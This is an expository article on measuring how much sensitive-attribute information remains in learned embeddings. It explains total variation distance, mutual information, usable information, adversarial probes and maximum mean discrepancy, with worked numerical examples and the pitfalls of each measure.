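# Measuring Sensitive Information Left in Learned Representations: Maximum Mean Discrepancy and Adversarial Probes

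## Why leftover sensitive information in embeddings is measured

An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from one person's data, for instance a face photograph, a medical scan or a loan application. The function that computes it, called the encoder, is a neural network in most current systems. The encoders in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned each chest X-ray into 768 numbers. A person would learn nothing from looking at these numbers, but a second, much smaller model can use them to predict a collapsed lung without the X-ray. This makes embeddings easy to share and reuse, often for tasks that nobody had in mind when they built the encoder.

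The same small model can also predict properties that ought to stay hidden, such as sex, race, age group or an illness. Such a property is called a sensitive attribute and is usually written S, while the embedding is written Z. Researchers have proposed many removal methods, which are procedures for reducing the information about S in Z. Some change how the encoder learns, and others edit the finished embeddings. These methods often leave some of the information behind, and evaluators have to measure it because they can't see it by looking at the embeddings. One common measurement is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the embeddings of one group and those of another. Another is the accuracy of a probe, a new classifier that an evaluator trains on the finished embeddings to predict S and then tests on people who were not in its training data.

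### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the race column before encoding the data does not reliably hide people's race, because other columns can reveal it. This approach is commonly called "fairness by unawareness", and Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give the standard reason it fails, which is that postcode and ethnicity are correlated in the United States and elsewhere. Suppose a lender's records cover two postcodes with 1,000 people each, and that 900 people in the first and 100 in the second belong to an ethnic minority. Even without the ethnicity column, guessing "minority" for everyone in the first postcode and "majority" for everyone in the second would be right for 1,800 of the 2,000 people. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, recall redlining, in which lenders deliberately used a loan applicant's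 neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class.

Real records have many columns, and several that each weakly predict the sensitive attribute can together predict it strongly. Photographs, scans and recordings have no sensitive column to delete.

Sensitive information left in embeddings raises two concerns, and Edwards and Storkey (2015) begin *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* with both. The first is that decisions will treat groups differently. Cerrato and colleagues cite Amazon's experimental hiring software, which reportedly marked down résumés containing words like "women's", and COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Embeddings can cause similar problems. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova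 and Roth (2018) describe word embeddings in which "doctor" is closer to "man" than to "woman", and note that a job search built on them might rank men above equally qualified women.

The second worry is that someone who receives embeddings for one purpose may use them to find out private facts, which can do harm even if no decision is based on the embeddings. In the case that He and colleagues study, a recipient permitted only to detect collapsed lungs could also work out which patients have a chest tube, and so who has had invasive treatment. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, a 2026 audit of audio embeddings, considers a recipient who has no access to the recordings but tries to recover the speaker's identity and gender.

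Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied vectors that a hospital might save when a language model summarises patients' stays. They averaged the model's internal states over the whole input text and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's recorded race from that average. It was correct about 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five equally large groups. The prediction is unreliable for any one patient, but a hospital that restricts access to the notes and shares the vectors freely still discloses some of the restricted information.

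### Cleaning data for strangers

When one company both encodes the data and makes the decisions, an auditor can examine the decisions without testing the embeddings. But if the company sends the embeddings to others, the decisions that matter will be made later by people it may never meet, so the auditor can test only the embeddings.

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) adopt an arrangement from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an impartial party maps individuals to embeddings that hide group membership, and vendors build whatever classifiers they like using only those embeddings. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, a 2018 paper, describes the same split in online advertising, where a data owner sells datasets to firms that sell predictions. McNamara and colleagues add an overseer. A credit bureau might clean the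 data, a bank might use it to decide on loans, and a government authority would check the bureau's guarantees. The bureau does not need to know which of the bank's customers defaulted, because the guarantees McNamara and colleagues propose hold for any prediction task. Cerrato and colleagues have the regulator clean the data instead. They think this division of labour is the only advantage that other fairness techniques cannot match. An organisation that only wants its own decisions to be fair has alternatives that are easier to interpret and usually perform at least as well on tabular data.

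Research groups do share embeddings. In February 2023, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues published *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, a collection available to credentialed researchers.

The party that cleans a representation would like to promise that any classifier trained on it will be fair, even if the recipient wants to discriminate, as *FARE*, a 2022 paper on certified fairness, puts it. This is difficult because that party cannot foresee every recipient. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) says that the methods of the time gave guarantees only against users whom the designer had specified in advance. Chouldechova and Roth note that a recipient with a more powerful model than the one used for cleaning may recover the sensitive attribute, which leaves auditors and regulators unsure of what they can certify.

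McNamara and colleagues also notice an incentive problem. If a particular classifier's failure to discriminate is the evidence that the data are clean, a bank that cares only about profit has a reason to show the regulator a weak classifier, because a weaker classifier makes the data look cleaner.

The phrase "users who never see S" means only that the sender withholds the S labels. Recipients may have some of their own. In the hospital example of He and colleagues, the attacker is a participating site that knows from its own records which of its patients have a chest tube. It trains a classifier on those patients' embeddings and applies it to other patients' embeddings. An evaluator does the same thing with a probe, which is one reason to take probes seriously as a measurement.

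### From 2013 to 2015

Zemel and colleagues' method uses a small set of prototypes, which are typical points in the data space. A person's embedding is a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher values for nearer prototypes. Training balances three aims: the embedding should allow a rough reconstruction of the original data, it should predict the outcome of interest, and the two groups should have the same average probability on every prototype. Training pursues the third aim by penalizing the sum of the gaps between the group averages.

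They then tested how much information about S remained in two ways. They trained a predictor of S on the embeddings, and its accuracy fell well towards 0.5, which they took as random guessing. They noted that this result was specific to their way of predicting S. They also computed the largest gap on any prototype, which was 0.0027 on census data, and concluded that the embedding had in effect lost S.

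Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that this caution was justified. They reran the prototype method on the same census data, and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, recovered information about S from the embeddings. They also explained how the penalty could miss such information. Suppose half of one group has probability 0 on a prototype and the other half has probability 1, while everyone in the second group has 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but the groups can be told apart perfectly from the individual probabilities.

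Their own method starts from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into an embedding with some randomness and then reconstructs the data from it. They give S separately to the part that reconstructs the data, so that reconstruction relies less on the embedding containing S. The embedding can still depend on S, particularly when S is correlated with the outcome that the embedding should predict, so they added MMD as a penalty. With a suitable measure of similarity between points, MMD compares the whole distributions of the two groups, not just their averages, and in the limit of unlimited data it is zero only if the distributions are identical. On a large hospital dataset, a linear classifier and the random forest both predicted S better than chance from embeddings trained without the penalty. With the penalty, only the random forest did.

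Working at the same time as Louizos and colleagues, Edwards and Storkey used a classifier instead of MMD. They alternated between training the classifier to predict S from the embedding and changing the encoder to make the classifier do worse. A classifier used this way is called a training adversary. An encoder that gives everyone the same embedding would hide S completely but be useless, so the objective also rewards reconstructing the data and predicting the outcome. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder almost no signal about how to improve, and a bad one gives it a misleading signal. Edwards and Storkey knew of the MMD approach and said it was not yet clear when to prefer it to an adversary.

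After 2015, developers could use either quantity as a penalty during training, and evaluators could use either to measure the sensitive information left afterwards. Arthur Gretton and colleagues had introduced MMD in 2006 as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, and researchers in this area first used it as a penalty. They were already using the classifier of S as a measure in 2013, and it became a penalty two years later. Louizos and colleagues trained with MMD and evaluated the result with classifiers.

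Using the same measure for training and evaluation can be misleading. An encoder trained to lower a measure will usually score low on it, even if the embeddings still contain information about S. Similarly, an adversary may fail at the end of training because the encoder has adapted to that one network's weaknesses. The evaluator therefore has to train a new classifier as the probe, once the embeddings no longer change. Liu and colleagues use one classifier to guide the training of their summarisation model and two others, one linear and one a small neural network, to test the frozen embeddings afterwards.

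### The datasets

A handful of datasets come up again and again.

- Adult contains census records of 45,222 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. One of its columns has the values "husband" and "wife", so it is a fair test of what deleting the sex column achieves.
- COMPAS holds records of defendants whom the tool of that name had scored. The task is to predict reoffending and the sensitive attribute is race.
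- Heritage Health covers 147,473 patients. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the sensitive attribute is age, which Zemel and colleagues split at 65.
- Bias in Bios is a collection of short professional biographies from the web, with occupation as the task and gender as the sensitive attribute.
- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels for each photograph. A researcher picks one label as the task and another as the sensitive attribute.

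Comparisons across papers need some care. Louizos and colleagues describe the sensitive attribute in Adult as age, while Zemel and colleagues and Edwards and Storkey use gender. This is probably a slip, since their plot of the Adult embeddings colours men and women differently, but a reader who relied on the text would be comparing two different problems. CelebA has a different limitation, which is that many of its labels, such as smiling or wearing a hat, are not sensitive information. They are still useful because they can be paired in many ways. He and colleagues used 85 pairs, ranging from labels with no association to labels with a strong one.

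### What a good reading is worth

A hospital or credit bureau might apply a removal method to its embeddings and then find that the MMD between the groups is close to zero and that a probe for S does no better than guessing. What conclusions would these results justify?

A low MMD or a failed probe is not enough to support the conclusion the sender would like to draw, that S is gone and therefore no recipient can infer it and no decision can depend on it. The MMD result holds for one way of measuring similarity between points, on one sample of people. The probe result holds for one classifier, with the training data and settings the evaluator gave it. A recipient could use another classifier, more data, or facts about the patients that the evaluator never had. How much a regulator should rely on either result depends on whether mathematics or harder testing can support the sender's conclusion,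 and for which kinds of recipient.

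## What it means for an embedding to contain information about an attribute

An embedding Z contains information about a sensitive attribute S if the two are statistically dependent, which means that the distribution of embeddings differs between groups. Any such dependence is leakage. If Z and S are independent and 12 percent of men have embeddings in some region of the space, then so do 12 percent of women, and the same holds for every other region. Someone who sees a person's embedding then learns nothing about that person's sex.

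Independence is a strong guarantee because it holds for everything a recipient computes from Z. Suppose a bank turns each embedding into a credit score and approves everyone above a threshold. The approved applicants are those whose embeddings lie in a certain region, and every region contains the same share of each group, so the approval rates are equal. The same argument works for any other function of Z, even one the bank designed to discriminate. This is why the condition has two names. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) points out that privacy researchers call it perfect privacy and fairness researchers call it perfect demographic parity, and *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) gives the same two names.

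Independence of Z and S limits only what a recipient can learn about S from Z alone. Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin for each person and releases the person's true group after heads and the opposite group after tails. The released value is independent of S, but anyone who obtains the list of tosses can work out S exactly. In practice, recipients combine embeddings with other data, such as addresses or purchase records, and independence of Z and S does not prevent the combination from revealing S.

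An embedding that is independent of the sensitive attribute can still be useful. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with points in a plane, where the task is to predict whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. One group forms two clusters in the upper half of the plane, and the other forms two clusters in the lower half. If the encoder reverses both signs for everyone in the lower group, the two groups land on the same two clusters and nobody can tell them apart. The task is still easy, because one cluster contains the points with matching signs and the other contains the rest. Finding such an encoder is harder. When Balunović and colleagues trained encoders against an adversary on this problem from 100 random starting points, the embeddings rarely hid the group completely.

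### The best possible guess

Evaluators can measure how strongly the embedding Z depends on the attribute S with the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of Z in two groups defined by S. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If Z has a finite number of possible values, TV is half the sum, over those values, of the absolute difference between each value's probabilities in the two groups.

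Take an embedding with only three possible values, and two groups of 1,000 people each.

| Value of Z | Probability in group 0 | Probability in group 1 | Difference | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | group 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | either |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | group 1 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2.

TV also fixes the accuracy of the best possible classifier of S. Any such classifier amounts to a set A of embeddings for which it outputs "group 0", with "group 1" as the output for all others. Write P₀(A) and P₁(A) for the shares of each group whose embeddings are in A. If the groups are equally large, the classifier's accuracy is

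½ P₀(A) + ½ (1 − P₁(A)) = ½ + ½ (P₀(A) − P₁(A)).

The best choice of A makes P₀(A) − P₁(A) as large as possible. That maximum is TV, so the best accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, which is 60 percent in the example. Counting people gives the same answer. Guessing group 0 for a and b, and group 1 for c, is right for 800 people in group 0 and 400 in group 1, or 1,200 out of 2,000.

For groups of unequal size, the formula gives the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares classified correctly in each group.

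Papers scale TV differently. *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) uses the sum of absolute differences without halving it, and writes the lowest possible error rate as 1/2 minus a quarter of that sum. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) calls the unhalved sum the total variation distance. In the example, the unhalved sum is 0.4, and putting it into the formula above would wrongly give a best accuracy of 70 percent.

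### Counting in bits

Mutual information, I(Z;S), is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about S. If someone belongs to group 0 with probability p, the uncertainty about their group is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. If the two groups are the same size and we haven't seen the embedding, p is one half and the uncertainty is 1 bit.

In the example, a person with the value a belongs to group 0 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty about the group. The value b leaves the uncertainty unchanged at 1 bit. A person with the value c belongs to group 1 with probability two thirds, which leaves 0.918 bits. These values occur in 40, 30 and 30 percent of people, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.957 bits. The mutual information is the reduction from 1 bit, or about 0.043 bits.

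The mutual information looks negligible next to a best accuracy of 60 percent, so reporting leakage in bits can easily make it sound smaller than it is. This happens because mutual information falls roughly with the square of the differences between the groups. Halving the differences in the table lowers TV to 0.1 and the best accuracy to 55 percent, but it cuts the mutual information to a quarter of what it was, about 0.011 bits.

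The two quantities can also rank embeddings differently. Suppose the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.2, 0.8 and 0 in one group and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. TV is still 0.2 and the best accuracy is still 60 percent, but the mutual information is 0.2 bits, almost five times its value in the original example. One person in five has an embedding that reveals their group with certainty, whereas in the original example nobody's group could be inferred with more than two-thirds certainty. The best accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, which matters a great deal to the people concerned if S is an illness.

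TV and mutual information are both zero exactly when Z and S are independent. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) uses mutual information to state the goal of removal: Z should have low mutual information with S and, among people with the same S, high mutual information with the original data. *Fair Representations by Compression* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) describes both the MMD penalty and the adversary's loss as ways of approximating I(Z;S). The approximation is loose, since a perfect MMD and a perfect adversary would both detect any dependence but give different values for its strength.

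### Why samples are not enough

The probabilities in the example were known, but an evaluator has only a sample of embeddings. Each embedding has perhaps 768 coordinates with many decimal places, so practically no two people in the sample have the same one, and each embedding occurs in only one group. If the evaluator uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, the groups appear not to overlap. The estimated TV is then 1 and the estimated mutual information is at its maximum, even if someone assigned S by tossing a coin. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for continuous distributions this estimate of TV remains unreliable however large the sample is.

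Sorting the embeddings into coarse bins does not help much. Splitting each of 768 coordinates into "high" and "low" gives 2⁷⁶⁸ bins, a number with 232 digits. Jiao and colleagues report that, for an embedding with k possible values, even the best methods need more than about k/ln k samples to estimate the distance reliably. Keeping only 30 coordinates would still give about a billion bins and require about 50 million people. It would also miss any leakage in the other coordinates or within a bin.

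Estimating the error rate of the best classifier is even harder without assumptions about the distributions. Jiao and colleagues quote an older theorem showing that, for every estimation method and sample size, there are distributions for which the estimate is off by an average of 0.25, or as close to 0.25 as one likes. With two equally large groups, the true rate always lies between 0 and 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.25 that ignores the data is never off by more than 0.25. No method can guarantee a smaller average error than that in the worst case.

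Lower bounds are much easier to get. No classifier can be more accurate than 1/2 + TV/2, so a probe that is right for 58 percent of new people, half of them from each group, shows that TV is at least 0.16, apart from sampling error. MMD also gives a lower bound, since a result from Sriperumbudur and colleagues implies that TV is at least half the MMD if the measure of similarity between points never exceeds 1. But a sender who wants to promise that little information remains needs an upper bound. The loss of Song and colleagues' adversary gives an upper bound on the mutual information only if the adversary is optimal. Their other upper bound always holds, but it also limits what the embedding can retain about everything else, so lowering it makes the embedding less useful.

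*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method that works for all distributions can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a modest sample. With 1,000 samples, the largest lower bound such a method can guarantee is about 27 bits. An embedding can contain at most 1 bit of information about a sensitive attribute with two values, which is far below this limit, so the result matters little here.

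Balunović and colleagues obtain an upper bound by restricting the encoder. An ordinary network can map many different inputs to the same embedding, so computing how probable each embedding is in each group is impractical. They instead use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that allow this probability to be calculated exactly from the probability of the input. Each group has its own flow, and training brings the two distributions of embeddings together. Anyone who knows the input distributions can then calculate TV, and from it a limit on the accuracy of every possible classifier. The researchers had to estimate the input distributions, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. In their experiments on tabular data, none of the adversaries they tried exceeded the calculated limits.

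### A secret in the sixth decimal

Suppose an embedding is independent of S and has coordinates between 0 and 1. We then replace the sixth decimal digit of the first coordinate with the person's group number, 0 or 1, so 0.482917 becomes 0.482910 or 0.482911. If the two groups are equally large, the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit, its maximum, and TV rises from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier can now identify every person's group by reading that digit.

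An ordinary classifier trained on 10,000 of these embeddings would do no better than chance. A linear classifier would fail because the two groups' averages differ by only one millionth on a coordinate whose values are spread from 0 to 1. A more flexible classifier would have to switch its answer about 200,000 times over that range, and 10,000 examples are far too few to learn where. Copying the label of the most similar person in the training data would also fail, because the similarity comes from the other digits and coordinates. MMD with any ordinary similarity measure would not detect the difference between the groups either, since moving a point by a millionth hardly changes its similarity to other points.

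If they suspect the trick, a recipient can recover S with one line of code and a sender can erase the digit by rounding to five decimals. Real encoders are unlikely to encode S so simply. But if S helps to reconstruct the data or predict the outcome, adversarial training favours encoders that keep S in a form the adversary cannot use.

### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited means. The observer has a predictive family V, a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor outputs a probability for every possible value of S. Its loss on one person is −log of the probability it gave to that person's true group, so confident mistakes are expensive. The definition then takes three steps:

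- H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can achieve when they receive Z.
- H_V(S|∅) is the lowest average loss they can achieve without Z.
- The usable information is the difference, I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|Z).

V must also allow predictors to ignore Z, so that receiving an embedding never makes the observer worse off.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which was 0.043 bits in the three-value example. Usable information falls to 0.030 bits if the observer's predictors can distinguish only a from "not a", and to zero if they can distinguish only b from "not b", since b is equally common in both groups. In the hidden-digit example, usable information is practically zero for linear classifiers but 1 bit once V includes a function that reads the sixth decimal. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via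 Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the same general point that total information can be high while usable information is low if an embedding encodes something in a highly nonlinear way.

Training a probe estimates usable information, where V is determined by the kind of classifier the evaluator trains. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too complex, the error of this estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of people halves the error. A very rich V needs more data, because its predictors can fit chance patterns in the sample.

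The guarantee from the beginning of this section does not hold for usable information. If Z is independent of S, no computation on Z can bring the information back, but computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted text. In principle, unlimited computing power could turn the encrypted text back into the original, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. A language model can predict the label from the original but learns almost nothing from the encrypted version until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a recipient of the hidden-digit embedding could copy the sixth decimal into a new coordinate, and a linear classifier that had failed before would then classify perfectly.

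Xu and colleagues also trained embeddings to resist one family of attackers and tested them against that family and two others. The three families were a distance-weighted vote among training examples, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. The tests used the Adult and Heritage Health data and a set of German credit records. An attacker usually extracted the least from embeddings trained against its own family. In one case, the groups looked evenly mixed in a plot of embeddings trained to resist the voting method, but the two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. A recipient of the embeddings could train such small, ordinary networks without special skill.

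### Which notion should count

A sender who publishes embeddings has good reason to worry about all the information they contain, because published data cannot be recalled and attackers will have better methods in later years. Balunović and colleagues add that stronger adversaries have repeatedly recovered attributes that adversarial training was supposed to remove from embeddings. They also cite proposed rules that would hold organisations accountable if they cannot guarantee non-discrimination. They therefore want a limit that holds for every adversary, which means a limit on TV.

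Xu and colleagues object that the classical definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real observer has. By that definition, an encrypted file reveals as much as the original if an attacker could in principle work out the key. An invertible network also leaves mutual information unchanged, whatever it does to the data, because it removes no information.

I(Z;S) is too strict for many purposes, but the comparison with encryption is weaker than it seems. Cryptographers take V to be every algorithm an attacker could feasibly run, and they design the cipher around a mathematical problem they believe no such algorithm can solve. An evaluator whose two-layer network fails to predict S has no comparable reason to think a three-layer network would also fail.

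How much of an embedding's information an observer can use also depends on what other data the observer has. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that to train an attack, someone with access to embeddings must also know S for some of the same people and match those people to their embeddings. A hospital with its own patient records can do both, and even a stranger can sometimes succeed with very little data. In the hidden-digit example, a stranger might notice that the sixth decimal is always 0 or 1 and sort everyone into two groups. Knowing the sex of one person would then be enough to label everyone.

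For an ordinary downstream model, usable information is a better guide than mutual information. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict who will repay a loan, and the embeddings contain the hidden digit. The digit has practically no effect on the bank's decisions. An auditor who insisted on zero mutual information would reject these embeddings, or demand a harsher removal method that also destroys information about repayment, without making any decision fairer. But the conclusion that the digit is harmless would apply only to this bank and this kind of model. It might not hold if the bank switched to a larger network, or if someone at the bank searched for the digit in order to discriminate.

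## Maximum mean discrepancy between groups

TV determines how accurate the best possible classifier of S can be, but an ordinary sample of embeddings with hundreds of coordinates is too small to estimate it reliably. MMD is another distance between the same two distributions, and a modest sample is enough to estimate it. However, its value depends on how the evaluator measures similarity between points, so two evaluators can get very different numbers from the same embeddings.

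### Average similarity within and between groups

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two embeddings and returns a number for how similar they are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings and σ is the bandwidth. Identical embeddings have similarity 1. With a bandwidth of 1, the similarity is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. A larger bandwidth makes the similarity fall more slowly with distance.

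Squared MMD combines three averages of this similarity:

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average kernel similarity between the representations of two random members of group 0, plus the same average for group 1, minus twice the average similarity between a random member of group 0 and a random member of group 1.

If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. If the groups differ, people tend to be more similar to members of their own group than to members of the other, and MMD is positive. Kernels must be positive definite, which guarantees that MMD is never negative.

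The embedding in the previous section has three possible values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in group 1. Suppose the kernel is 1 for two people with the same value and 0 otherwise. Two members of group 0 then match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, two members of group 1 with probability 0.34, and one member of each with probability 0.32. Squared MMD is therefore 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.08. With this kernel, squared MMD always equals the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' probabilities, here 0.2² + 0² + 0.2².

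### The largest difference between group averages

The name comes from a second definition, which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proves equivalent to the first. For any function f that assigns a number to each embedding, the difference in means is the mean of f in group 0 minus its mean in group 1. MMD is the largest such difference over all functions in a certain class.

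The kernel determines the class. It contains functions of the form

f(t) = a₁k(c₁, t) + a₂k(c₂, t) + …,

and the limits of such sums. With a Gaussian kernel, each term is a smooth bump centred on a point c, with height a and a width set by the bandwidth. The sum of aᵢaⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs of bumps must not exceed 1. This prevents f from taking very large values or changing very quickly. The function with the largest difference, called the witness function, is proportional to a point's average similarity to group 0 minus its average similarity to group 1.

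TV is defined similarly, except that f may be any function that equals 1 on some set of embeddings and 0 elsewhere. Such a function can single out the exact embeddings in a sample, which is why the groups in a sample seem not to overlap at all. The smooth functions in MMD cannot do this. Gretton and colleagues show that the error in estimating MMD from a sample shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the constant in their bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

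The class must still be rich enough to detect every kind of difference. If the kernel is the ordinary product of two embeddings, x·y, then MMD is the distance between the two group averages. That distance is zero in Louizos and colleagues' example against the prototype method, where one group is split evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone in the other has 0.5. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.5 gives a squared MMD of about 0.35 for the same groups. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two also fails, because it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

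A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/σ), are characteristic at every bandwidth. The usual argument for MMD as a measure of leakage is that zero MMD with a characteristic kernel means Z and S are independent. However, this applies only when MMD is exactly zero with unlimited data, and it does not imply that a small MMD means little leakage.

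### Two overlapping groups

Suppose the embedding is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1. The TV between the two distributions is 0.383, and if the groups are equally large, the best classifier guesses group 1 for everyone above 0.5 and is right for 69.1 percent of people.

The average similarities in squared MMD here are exactly σ/√(σ² + 2) within each group and (σ/√(σ² + 2)) · exp(−1/(2(σ² + 2))) between the groups.

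| Bandwidth | Average similarity within a group | Average similarity between groups | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.0097 |

Squared MMD varies by a factor of 18 across the rows, even though the embeddings and the best accuracy are the same in every row. The kernel gives almost all pairs of people low similarity at bandwidth 0.1, even within the same group, and gives all pairs high similarity at bandwidth 10. Schrab (2025) shows in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* that, for kernels of this type, MMD approaches zero as the bandwidth becomes very small or very large, however different the distributions are.

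At bandwidth 1, the witness function is highest at about −0.94, crosses zero at 0.5 and is lowest at about 1.94. Its average is 0.21 in group 0 and −0.21 in group 1. The MMD is the difference between these averages, 0.42, and its square is the 0.177 in the table.

Dividing every embedding by 10 changes the means to 0 and 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.1. At a fixed bandwidth of 1, squared MMD falls from 0.177 to 0.0097, the same value the original embeddings would give at a bandwidth of 10. The embeddings still contain the same information, because multiplying by 10 recovers the originals, and the best classifier is still right 69.1 percent of the time. An encoder trained with a fixed-bandwidth MMD penalty can therefore lower the penalty just by shrinking its output.

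The reported value also depends on conventions. Some papers report MMD and others report its square, so the same result could appear as 0.42 or 0.177. Schrab writes the Gaussian kernel without the 2 in the denominator, and a bandwidth of 1 in that convention gives a squared MMD of 0.162. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant. A larger value may therefore reflect only a rescaled kernel.

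### Estimating MMD from a sample

With m people in group 0 and n in group 1, the most direct estimate replaces each average in the formula with the average over the sample:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The sums within each group include every person paired with themselves, and those pairs always have similarity 1. This makes members of the same group look more alike than they are, so the estimate is too high on average. The unbiased estimate leaves these pairs out and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead.

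The bias can be as large as the leakage an evaluator hopes to measure. Suppose both groups in the example have mean 0, so that the embedding contains no information about S, and the sample has 100 people from each group. The biased estimate then averages 2 × (1 − 0.577)/100, or about 0.0085, at bandwidth 1. This is nearly as high as the true value of 0.0097 for the groups that do differ, measured at bandwidth 10. At bandwidth 0.1, the bias is 0.019. The bias is inversely proportional to the sample size, so an evaluator who tests one removal method on 100 people per group and another on 10,000 could see a large difference between two equally good methods.

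The unbiased estimate of squared MMD averages zero when the groups do not differ, so it is often negative. A negative value is valid but has no real square root, which is why papers that report unsquared MMD usually use the biased estimate. Rounding negative values up to zero brings back some of the bias.

### Shuffling the labels

Even an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample, so the evaluator needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. Gretton and colleagues derive a threshold that is valid for any distribution. With 100 people per group and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 0.49 for the unsquared, biased estimate. In the two-group example at bandwidth 1, that estimate would typically be about 0.43, so the test would miss the difference in most samples, even though a classifier could predict a person's group correctly 69 percent of the time.

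A permutation test sets a threshold that suits the data at hand:

1. Compute MMD between the two groups.
2. Pool all the embeddings and assign the group labels again at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Compute MMD between the shuffled groups, and repeat this many times.
4. Report the share of all the values, including the original one, that are at least as large as the original. This is the p-value.

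If the embeddings do not depend on S, the real labels are one more random assignment, and a p-value below 0.05 occurs at most 5 percent of the time. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, it is 1/201, or about 0.005.

In the example with 100 people per group, the 5 percent threshold for the biased squared estimate is roughly 0.024 at bandwidth 1, and the estimate averages 0.186. At bandwidth 10, the threshold is about 0.0008 and the estimate averages 0.0099. The test detects the difference almost every time at either bandwidth, even though the squared MMD is 18 times as large at bandwidth 1. The bias doesn't distort the test because it affects the shuffled values equally. For these reasons, *Bellman Contraction under MMD* compares kernels by how often their permutation tests detect a difference rather than by their MMD values.

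In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) trained encoders to remove sensitive information, so that an MMD test would be unlikely to distinguish the sensitive groups but another test could still distinguish people with different task outcomes.

A permutation test measures the evidence that two groups differ, not the size of the difference. With enough people it will detect a difference too small to matter, and with too few it will miss a large one. Gretton and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. Suppose we draw 10,000 values from a continuous distribution and define a new distribution that is equally likely to return each of them. The TV distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, because the new one returns only those 10,000 values and the original has zero probability of returning any of them. But about 60 percent of samples of 100 from the new distribution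 contain no repeats, and no test, with MMD or any other statistic, can distinguish those from samples of the original.

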